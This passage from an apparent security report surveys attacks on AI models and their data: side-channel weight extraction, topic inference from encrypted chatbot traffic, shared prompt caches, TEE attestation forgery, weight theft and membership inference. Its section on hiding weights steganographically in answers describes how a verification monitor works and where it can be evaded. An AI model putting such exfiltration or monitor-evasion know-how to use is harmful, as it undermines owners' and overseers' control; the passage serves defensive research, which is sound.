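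The attack narrows the possible architectures but doesn't always leave just one. In the version published in 2020, Yan and colleagues reduced more than 5.4 × 10¹² candidate architectures for VGG-16, an image classifier, to 16. For the more complicated ResNet-50, they reduced 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512. Their 2018 tests on Intel's matrix library left 64 candidates for VGG-16 and 6,144 for ResNet-50. An attacker could train the remaining candidates and keep the most accurate. This is feasible for 16 candidates but slow for thousands, since each one takes hours or days to train.

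Cloud companies can prevent much of this leak by dividing the cache between tenants, which some Intel processors support. Each tenant then has less cache, so its programs run somewhat slower, though Yan and colleagues consider the added security worth the slowdown. Storing a separate copy of shared code for each tenant stops Flush+Reload but not Prime+Probe. Giving each tenant a separate server stops both, but leaves more machines partly idle. Large language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs) and often occupy whole servers, so the attack on ordinary processors poses little threat to them.

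### Reading weights from a GPU

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights by measuring the radio signals from two small Nvidia GPUs, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, which are used in devices such as cameras and drones. The attacker knows the architecture and the inputs. They guess one weight at a time, predict how strong the chip's signal should be for each input, and keep the guess whose predictions best match the measurements.

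The predictions work because the signal's strength depends partly on how many 1s are in the binary form of the number the chip is handling. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a weight is 2 or 5.

| Input | Result if the weight is 2 | Ones | Result if the weight is 5 | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 (binary 110) | 2 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 |
| 13 | 26 (binary 11010) | 3 | 65 (binary 1000001) | 2 |

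If the signal is weaker for the second input, the weight is probably 5. Thousands of other operations run on the GPU at the same time and hide this difference in any single measurement, so the attacker must average a huge number of measurements. A layer adds up its products one after another, so once the attacker knows the first weight, they can predict the running total and test guesses for the second.

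On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image classifier, using up to 20 million recordings that took ten days to collect. On the Orin Nano, they extracted 316 from one layer. The full model has millions of parameters, and its weights were random rather than trained. Once the recordings were ready, each weight took five or six minutes of computing, so a million weights would take about ten years on one machine, though the work is easy to divide. The researchers say that extracting the full model was beyond their means but not those of a well-funded company or state. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a 2026 survey, cites the attack as evidence that commercial, closed-source GPU platforms are vulnerable, which is a fair conclusion for small boards that an attacker can take home.

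### From a small board to a data centre

A GPU has units called streaming multiprocessors. The Jetson Nano has one, the Orin Nano has eight, and Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 132. Horvath and colleagues expect the attack to extend to large GPUs, but the attacker would have to find the active multiprocessors on each chip and might need a probe for each one. A large language model is also spread over many chips. At five minutes per weight, recovering the 2.8 trillion weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 27 million years of machine time.

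Pankner, Gnad and colleagues write in *Leaking at the Edge* that attacks relying on physical access are not feasible in data centres. This is probably too strong, since employees and contractors have access, but they would have far easier ways to obtain the weights than measuring radio waves. The risk is greater for a company that ships its model inside a product. Pankner and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU to recover the inputs, which on such devices can include medical images. If the hospital put its classifier in a bedside monitor, patients' data might be at risk along with the weights.

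Cryptographers usually defend against timing attacks with constant-time code, whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on the secret. To hide the sizes of a network's layers this way, the owner would have to make every layer as large as the largest. The hospital's network would then need 400 multiplications instead of 230, or 74% more. This would not stop *BarraCUDA*, because the radio signal also depends on the numbers being multiplied. Against such attacks, Horvath and colleagues suggest shielding the chip, shuffling the order of the multiplications, or masking, which combines the numbers with random ones during the calculation. They warn that masking slows the network, which may rule it out for devices that must react in real time. Nvidia acknowledged their findings and advised customers to prevent physical access to the devices.

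### Topics from encrypted traffic

Someone watching a chatbot user's network connection may be able to learn about the conversation. TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, hides a message's contents but not its length, because the encrypted message is longer than the original by a small, fixed amount. Many chatbots send each token as soon as the model produces it, so packet sizes reveal the tokens' lengths.

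Suppose the answer begins "You may have diabetes" and each word is sent in its own packet with 100 bytes of overhead. Counting the spaces, the four words have 3, 4, 5 and 9 characters, so the packets are 103, 104, 105 and 109 bytes long. Many other phrases have the same word lengths, but far fewer make sense in an answer. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used a language model to reconstruct likely sentences from such sequences. They found the weakness at many companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and reported it in 2024.

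An observer can identify the topic of an encrypted conversation with a language model without recovering the words. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to 28 language models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the size and timing of the encrypted packets, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

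The main score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and the best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives 17 models above 98%, but its results show only 12. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the topic.

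McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the classifiers would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they report 100% precision while catching at least 20% of the target conversations. However, the test was too small to show that an observer would have no false alarms in real traffic. For Claude 3 Haiku, the estimated precision is 100% at a recall of 5% but 2.3% at a recall of 10%. One false alarm among about 2,300 test conversations would explain the drop, since it scales up to about four false alarms per 10,000 conversations, compared with an average of 0.1 correct detections. The researchers call the figures projections and advise caution. An observer could do better, though, by collecting more training data, which improved the classifiers, or by waiting for several suspicious conversations from the same person.

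Timing can reveal other details. Some services have a small model guess several tokens ahead and a large model check them together, so predictable passages arrive faster. McDonald and Bar Or describe work by Carlini and Nasr that used these changes in speed to distinguish between prompts. They also describe an attack in which the total response time reveals the number of tokens, which can indicate the language of a translation.

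### Padding and batching

McDonald and Bar Or tested three fixes on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model for which the fixes worked unusually badly.

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger packets |
| Sending five tokens together | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

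Batching did more for most of the other models tested. At 50 tokens per second, sending tokens in groups of five delays the first token in each group by less than a tenth of a second, which few readers would notice. But batching is not reliable on its own. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus already sent an average of 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99.1%. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 at a time, and the attack scored 83.5%.

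Sending packets of equal size at equal intervals would hide much more. But the service would have to run at the pace of its slowest tokens or send empty packets whenever the model fell behind, and an observer could still see how long the answer took. To hide that too, the service would have to pad short answers to the length of long ones.

Providers chose padding, the fix with the least overhead. Cloudflare had added random padding after the 2024 warning, and OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a similar measure after McDonald and Bar Or contacted providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other companies declined or did not reply. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports Microsoft's view that padding reduces the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk.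 The classifier still scored 92.9% with padding, but almost half the conversations in that test were about the target topic. In real traffic, where such conversations are rare, even a small increase in false alarms would make the classifier useless for picking out individuals.

### Shared prompt caches

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. To start answering sooner, a service with prefix caching stores the results and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. If customers share this cache, one customer can send a guess and learn from a quick response that somebody else recently sent the same text.

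Suppose a clinic's letters all follow one template, with a patient's name followed by a diagnosis. If the cache speeds up only full matches, an attacker who considers 1,000 names and 200 diagnoses would have to try up to 200,000 letters. If it also speeds up partial matches, the attacker can find the name first and then the diagnosis, in at most 1,200 guesses. Caches that store text only in long blocks make this harder, because the attacker has to guess a whole block. The attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, so the attacker can't check a timing by repeating a guess until the service has deleted the stored copy.

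In *InputSnatch* (2024), which McDonald and Bar Or summarise, Zheng and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on prefix caches. They also attacked semantic caches, which reuse results for prompts with a similar meaning, so the attacker does not need the exact words. For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested commercial services by sending a prompt from one account, then sending it from another and checking whether the response was faster than for new prompts. They found caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI. Several providers changed their systems after the researchers reported the problem.

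The best fix is to give each customer a separate cache. The provider then loses the savings from caching only on text that different customers have in common. The longest repeated text is often a business's own system prompt, which the business can still reuse across its requests. However, a separate cache for each business does not protect that business's users from one another. If the clinic's patients use a chatbot through the clinic's account, the clinic would need to ask for a separate cache for each patient or turn caching off for private text.

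### Encrypted memory and attestation

A hospital that runs a model on a rented cloud server normally has to trust the cloud company, whose administrators control the operating system and could read the model from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to make most of that trust unnecessary. The processor encrypts whatever the protected program stores in memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so the operating system can read only encrypted data.

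The hospital also needs to know that it is dealing with a real TEE before it sends the weights. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with the chip's secret key, producing an attestation. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against that of the software it expected. It sends the key that unlocks its model only if both match. Intel and AMD offer this protection for entire virtual machines, and Nvidia's confidential GPUs extend it to graphics processors. According to *TEE.fail*, a page from Georgia Tech, the aim is to protect programs and data even from attackers with full control of the system's software.

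Encrypted memory does not hide everything about a program. A chatbot in a TEE still sends packets of varying sizes.

### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the latest trusted execution environments (TEEs). They placed a small device between a memory module and its motherboard slot to record the encrypted data passing through. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory, whereas two attacks from the previous month, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on processors using the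 older DDR4.

Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, SC Media reports, so the same value stored at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. The researchers exploited this weakness without breaking the cipher. Suppose a program stores the digits of a secret key one at a time at the same address, and the encrypted value is "9f3c" for a 0 and "27b1" for a 1. An observer who learns that "9f3c" stands for 0 can recognise every later 0 at that address without decrypting anything.

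The researchers used this weakness to extract attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that the manufacturers' systems still classed as trusted. Anyone with such a key can sign a false attestation. The hospital's software would accept the signature and send its model to an unprotected machine. Nvidia's scheme relies partly on the processor's attestation, so the researchers could also use the stolen processor keys to run AI workloads outside a TEE while appearing to use a confidential GPU, without reading the GPU's own memory.

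Encrypting repeated values differently each time would close this leak, but it needs more memory and slows the processor. Intel's first TEEs, introduced in 2015, did this by mixing a counter into the encryption, but they protected only about 128 megabytes, and the weights of a large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. The encryption is also built into the processor, so a complete fix would probably require new chips.

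SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Both companies treat physical attacks of this kind as outside the threat model, the list of attacks their products are meant to resist. This limit is legitimate, but it leaves customers without protection from physical attacks by the cloud company, which can open any of its servers. A hospital that trusts the cloud company but worries about hackers or a rogue administrator working remotely still gets useful protection from a TEE. If it doesn't trust the company, a valid attestation is not enough, and it should keep the model on its own machines.

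## Stealing the weight files

A thief who copies the weight file gets the whole model at once. Distillation is usually cheaper, but it yields only an imitation.

### Where readable copies exist

An owner can encrypt weights on a disk, but a processor needs the decrypted values to compute with them, so readable copies exist wherever the model runs. During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips, and the training program regularly saves a copy, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Researchers load copies of finished models to test and fine-tune them. Inference servers, which answer customers' requests, hold many more copies, some in data centres owned by partner cloud companies. A few developers also install models on customers' own machines. Trusted execution environments can hide the weights of a running model from a server's administrators,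 but they do not stop every physical attack.

A thief needs only one of these copies. If an owner has ten, and each has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is 9.6%. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, therefore recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems.

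To run a stolen model, the thief needs its architecture, which the weight file may reveal, and enough computing power. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024, while Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million to train. The thief can also use the model without the owner's monitoring or restrictions.

### RAND's nine classes of attack

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. They sorted these into nine classes.

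| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw in software that the owner has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | Exploiting a weakness in the system that checks identities |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding another copy with weaker protection |
| AI-specific attacks | Extraction or distillation through the query interface |
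| Unusual access to data or networks | Side channels and wiretaps |
| Physical access | Planting a device in an office, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | Compromising a vendor's equipment or code |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or extorting an employee, or placing a spy in a job |

Real attacks often combine several methods. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a password storage company, whose breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Strong protection against one class of attack does little against another, since even the best firewall cannot stop a bribed employee.

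### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND also defines five levels of attacker, based on their people, time and money. Each has a matching security level (SL), and a system at that level could probably stop most attacks by those attackers.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Some measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates |
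| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Interfaces that make copying difficult, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on output, encrypted memory |
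| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of getting through each layer, one attempt in 100 would get through two layers, and one in 10,000 would get through four. This holds only if the layers fail independently. If one administrator's password opens all four, a thief has the same one in ten chance as with a single layer.

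The levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted a few dozen people at most to have access to the weights, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible. The report's count of methods that only states can use also varies, from eight in one chapter to "about a dozen" in the summary.

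In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach for any model connected to the internet. RAND's later report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, says developers could already build highly secure data centres with proven technology, including links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. But these centres would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They do not solve the problem of running a public chatbot at SL5.

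### What laboratories claim

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the security measures of ASL-3, the third of its own safety levels. Anthropic lists limits on outbound network traffic, two-person approval for sensitive access, control over the software on staff computers, and formal procedures for changing its systems. It says these measures protect the weights against non-state attackers. RAND's SL3 has broadly the same aim, but Anthropic chose which attackers its standard covers, so the two levels may not match exactly.

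In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This was a guess because laboratories do not publish the information.

If that estimate is roughly right, most laboratories remain exposed to ordinary operations by state-backed groups. RAND thinks the top countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so such a country could target all of them repeatedly.

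### Two leaks of model weights

RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders.

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Any approved researcher could pass on the file, so a thief did not have to break into Meta's systems. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it had no way to delete those that people had already downloaded.

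In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked version of an older Mistral model.

These leaks exposed the weights but not the training data or the full training process. They also show that a developer's own security can be a poor guide to how secure its model is, because a file on a customer's server has only the protection that the customer gives it.

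### The theft of Google's documents

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents about the hardware and software for training models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says they covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The reported list does not include model weights. Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded the files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company.

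Prosecutors first said he had taken more than 500 files, then raised the number to more than 1,000. While still at Google, he founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, that planned to build systems for training large models. He also had an intern use his Google badge so he would appear to be at work while he was in China.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence was "insufficient" to prove Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government during the period in question. The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison minus one day. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient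 for such a systematic theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000.

In October, the US sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to the case (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Documents like these are harder to guard than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that an owner can keep weights on a few secure servers, while knowledge of training methods is spread across code, messages and employees' memories. A researcher can give away a valuable technique in a conversation, but could not recite a trillion weights.

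### Using the size of the file

The prosecution's evidence in the Ding case included more than 2,000 pages. If these took up 200 megabytes, Ding could have sent them all in 33 minutes at 100 kilobytes per second. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1 terabyte (TB), which would take 116 days to send at the same speed.

| Outbound speed | 2,000 pages (200 MB) | 1 TB of weights | The same weights compressed to 0.5 TB |
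|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB per second | 20 seconds | 28 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 3 minutes | 12 days | 6 days |
| 100 kB per second | 33 minutes | 116 days | 58 days |

A limit on outbound traffic gives the owner of a large model time to notice a theft and stop it. It does not help the hospital, because the 243 weights in the hospital's model would fit into one short e-mail.

Anthropic uses such limits and can block traffic when it detects unusual volumes. In 2025, it expected eventually to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It did not claim to have done this yet. Some of the experts RAND interviewed called limits of this kind very useful and cheap, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

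Limiting outbound traffic is difficult partly because the servers that hold the weights must also send answers to customers. A token is about four bytes of text, so a customer who receives 50 tokens per second needs 200 bytes per second. With 10,000 customers at once, the service needs 2 MB per second, and a limit set at that rate would let 1 TB out in about six days. A busier service needs a higher limit, which would let a thief copy the weights faster.

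The limit must also apply to the system's total output. If each of 10,000 servers may send 100 kB per second, a thief who controls them all can send a different ten-thousandth of the file from each. Each share is 100 MB, so the theft takes 17 minutes instead of the 116 days it would take through one server.

Compression shortens the theft further. Developers often store weights in two bytes each, but a thief can round them to one byte or to half a byte, which allows only 16 values. The rounded model usually performs a little worse, which most thieves would accept. The leaked Miqu file was a rounded version. An owner should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing. If half a byte per weight is enough, the owner has to cut the limit from 100 to 50 kB per second to keep the theft at 116 days.

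### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls an inference server could also hide the weights inside its answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this use of steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent one.

Suppose the model assigns equal probability to "so" and "then" as the next word. The server can send "so" for a 0 and "then" for a 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and decodes them. The text reads normally, so a filter for strange wording or long strings of numbers does not detect the message. At one bit per token, however, sending 1 TB takes eight trillion tokens.

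Rinberg and colleagues make this harder by checking the server's random choices. A language model picks each word using a random number, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed can generate the same number again. Suppose "so" has probability 0.6 and "then" has 0.4. The server should pick "so" if the random number is below 0.6 and "then" otherwise. Something is wrong if the server sends "then" when the seed gives 0.35.

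A separate, trusted server runs this check, which takes less computing than writing the answer because a model can process a finished text in one pass instead of word by word. Typical systems process text this way three to ten times faster than they write it.

The check cannot be perfect, because two computers may round the same calculations differently even if neither has been tampered with. One may give "so" a probability of 0.6000 and the other 0.6001. If the random number is 0.60005, they will choose different words. The checker has to accept either word in such cases, and a thief can still use that choice to hide information.

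On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5%. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this would extend the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days, if the service sends about 1 TB a day. The one-day figure assumes that the thief can fill all the traffic with stolen data. They give the false alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a hundredfold difference.

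Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If a daily test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a server that isn't leaking weights has a 63% chance of triggering at least one in 100 days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) examines a type of test designed to keep the overall chance of a false alarm low however long monitoring continues.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a theft that takes months or years may leave the thief with a worthless model. Two hundred days is probably too short for the model to lose its value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model after 200 days would still take 57% of the original computing. A thief who stole a model that cost $200 million to train would therefore save about $113 million.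 The delay helps the owner more if they use it to find the compromised server.

The method also covers only this route, so it does not protect against the theft of a backup. It cannot detect a theft if the thief also controls the checking server.

### Whether weights should be secret

Some developers publish their weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Those who favour secrecy worry that criminals could use a published model without being monitored and train away its safeguards, and that rival companies or states would get an expensive model for free. They also point out that a developer can always publish secret weights later but cannot take them back once published. This is a good reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is.

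But waiting has drawbacks. Outsiders can study a secret model only as far as its owner allows. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues could verify their attack on the last layer because open models let them compare the results with the true weights, and Rinberg and colleagues tested their defence on open models too. Published weights also give customers more choice. The hospital could run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* finds preliminary evidence that open models could give the US military more suppliers and help with cybersecurity, maintenance and innovation, but calls for more work on costs and supply chain security.

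The value of protecting weight files depends largely on how long secrecy can stop others from gaining the same ability. Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) argues that once one developer has demonstrated an ability, others can reproduce it at a falling cost as hardware and methods improve and knowledge spreads. If the computing needed keeps halving every eight months, a $200 million training run would cost about $25 million two years later, even without cheaper chips.

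Keeping weights secret therefore delays the spread of a model's capabilities. The delay is most valuable when the model can do something dangerous that no published model can, provided that governments and companies use the time to prepare. If anyone can download a model that is at least as capable, the reasons for secrecy are mainly commercial.

Meta shared LLaMA's weights only with approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. It would be safer to let researchers run experiments on the owner's servers, where they could examine the model's internal workings without copying the weights. However, they would need the owner's permission and could lose access if the owner disliked their findings.

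### What an open developer can still protect

RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the weights are public. The developer may still want to protect its training data, training code, customers' conversations and the weights of its next model. An unreleased model needs the same protection as a closed one until it is published, especially if the developer has not finished testing whether it is safe to release.

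Publishing the weights can also reveal more than the developer intended. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can expose some of the methods used to create them. Publishing also gives everyone white-box access, so the hospital would need to test how much its classifier reveals about patients first.

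## Testing whether a record was in the training data

Before publishing its classifier, the hospital could test how well membership inference works against it, because anyone with a copy of a patient's record could try this attack.

### What membership reveals

Membership in the hospital's data set reveals little, since its 50,000 patients include healthy people as well as sick ones. It reveals much more when everyone in a data set has the same condition. Suppose an HIV clinic trains a model on its patients' ages, blood counts and other routine measurements to predict who will need a hospital stay. An insurer has the same measurements for one applicant and knows whether she was hospitalized. If the insurer finds that her record was in the training data, it learns that she has HIV, even though nothing in the record mentions it.

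In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) distinguish the harm of membership inference from what a model reveals about people in general. A model that links high blood glucose to diabetes lets anyone draw conclusions about every person with high blood glucose, including people whose records were not in the training data. No useful model can avoid revealing general patterns like this one. Membership inference concerns the extra risk people take when they let an organisation train on their records.

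### Lower loss on familiar records

Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a model usually predicts them better than similar records it has not seen. The difference grows when a model has many weights and few training records, or trains on the same records many times. The hospital's 243-weight network cannot fit 50,000 patients individually, so it probably leaks little, but a network with millions of weights could leak much more.

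The simplest attack, from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), queries the model once, computes its loss on the record, and guesses "member" if the loss is below a fixed threshold.

Shokri and colleagues had already used a more elaborate method. Their attacker trains several shadow models to imitate the target model, using data similar to the target's training data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, and so can label its answers "in" or "out". The attacker uses these labelled answers to train a classifier to recognise how a model responds to its training records. To test a record, the attacker sends it to the target, then gives the classifier the target's probabilities and the record's true category.

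"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" tested its method on models trained on 10,000 retail customers' records using Google's and Amazon's services. When half of the tested records came from the training data, the method's median accuracy in telling which ones did was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon. Accuracy for Google was still 90% when the attacker had no similar data and instead generated records by searching for inputs that the target model classified with high confidence. On a model trained on Texas hospital discharges, accuracy was over 70%.

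Later work made the attack easier to carry out. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used one shadow model instead of several and did not require the attacker to know the target model's structure. The attack that uses a fixed loss threshold came "surprisingly close" to the accuracy of Shokri's attack, according to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*.

### Why average accuracy misleads

An attack's true positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Average accuracy combines the two and hides which kind of error the attack makes. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members. One attack flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members, which gives 50 correct flags and 99 false ones. Another flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members, which gives 600 correct flags and 39,600 false ones.

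| Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate | Average accuracy on equal numbers | Correct flags if 1% of candidates are members | Correct flags if half are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 0.1% | 52% | 34% | 98% |
| Careless | 60% | 40% | 60% | 1.5% | 60% |

An attack that produces many false positives can have higher average accuracy than one that produces few, but when members are rare, nearly all the records it flags were not in the training data. The attack with few false positives misses most members but still seriously harms the few it identifies.

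*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed that the loss threshold attack is unreliable at identifying members. On a classifier trained on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack was 60% accurate overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Picking images at random would have given 50%. The attack was much better at identifying non-members, and none of the 1% of images with the highest loss were members.

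Another common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), has the same weakness. It is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. An attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about every other record has an AUC barely above 0.5. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

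### The likelihood-ratio attack

A fixed threshold fails because some records are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. LiRA, Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, measures separately for each record how much difference membership makes.

The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record in question and half without it. Each shadow model gives some probability p to the record's true category, which the attacker converts to

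φ = ln(p/(1 − p))

This is the formula that Tramèr and colleagues used to recover logits. The attacker uses it here because the φ values roughly follow a bell curve, while the probabilities and losses do not. The attacker computes the mean μ and variance σ² of φ for the models trained with the record ("in") and for those trained without it ("out"). Finally, the attacker queries the target model, computes its φ, and compares the heights of the two bell curves at that value:

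Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

A large Λ means that the target behaves like a model trained on the record. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate identifies more members than one based on the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces each model to its loss on one record and assumes normal distributions.

Suppose the hospital switches to a much larger network. Two patients had similar, ordinary measurements, but one stayed healthy and the other unexpectedly developed diabetes. For each patient, both bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.5.

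| | Healthy patient | Patient with diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical probability from models trained without the record (μ_out) | 0.968 (3.4) | 0.039 (−3.2) |
| Typical probability from models trained with it (μ_in) | 0.971 (3.5) | 0.231 (−1.2) |
| Hospital's model: probability and φ | 0.97 (3.48) | 0.20 (−1.39) |
| Loss | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| Likelihood ratio Λ | 1.01 | About 670 |

The loss threshold would flag the healthy patient and miss the one with diabetes. LiRA correctly finds no evidence about the healthy patient, since all models predict her outcome well. It finds strong evidence that the patient with diabetes was in the training data, because models trained without her record almost never give diabetes a probability as high as 0.20. Unusual patients are therefore the most exposed to this kind of test.

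Carlini and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred categories.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: members caught at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-10: average accuracy | CIFAR-100: members caught at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Shokri's shadow models | 0.3% | 59.6% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
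| LiRA | 8.4% | 63.8% | 27.6% | 82.6% |

The attack used 256 shadow models, which take about 26 hours to train at six minutes each. The attacker can use the same 256 models to test every record if each record appears in half of the training sets. A version that needs less computation trains only models without the record and measures how unusual the target's φ would be for such a model. For the patient with diabetes, about one in 7,000 such models would have a φ that high. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version identified at most a fifth fewer members, and it lets the attacker do all the training before choosing whom to test.

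The hospital could run LiRA on its own model more easily than an outsider, since it has the data and knows who is in it. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) offers a quicker check, which is the ratio between a model's loss on new records and its loss on training records. LiRA's success closely follows this ratio, and an owner can compute it without running any attack. The paper also notes that attacks using only a model's answers work nearly as well as those using its weights, because the loss is the strongest single sign of membership. Publishing the weights would therefore add little to the risk of membership inference if an interface already returns probabilities.

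### Near-chance results on language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text with a separate test portion, so the researchers could compare training text with unseen text from the same sources. The attacks' AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except GitHub code, where it reached 0.72.

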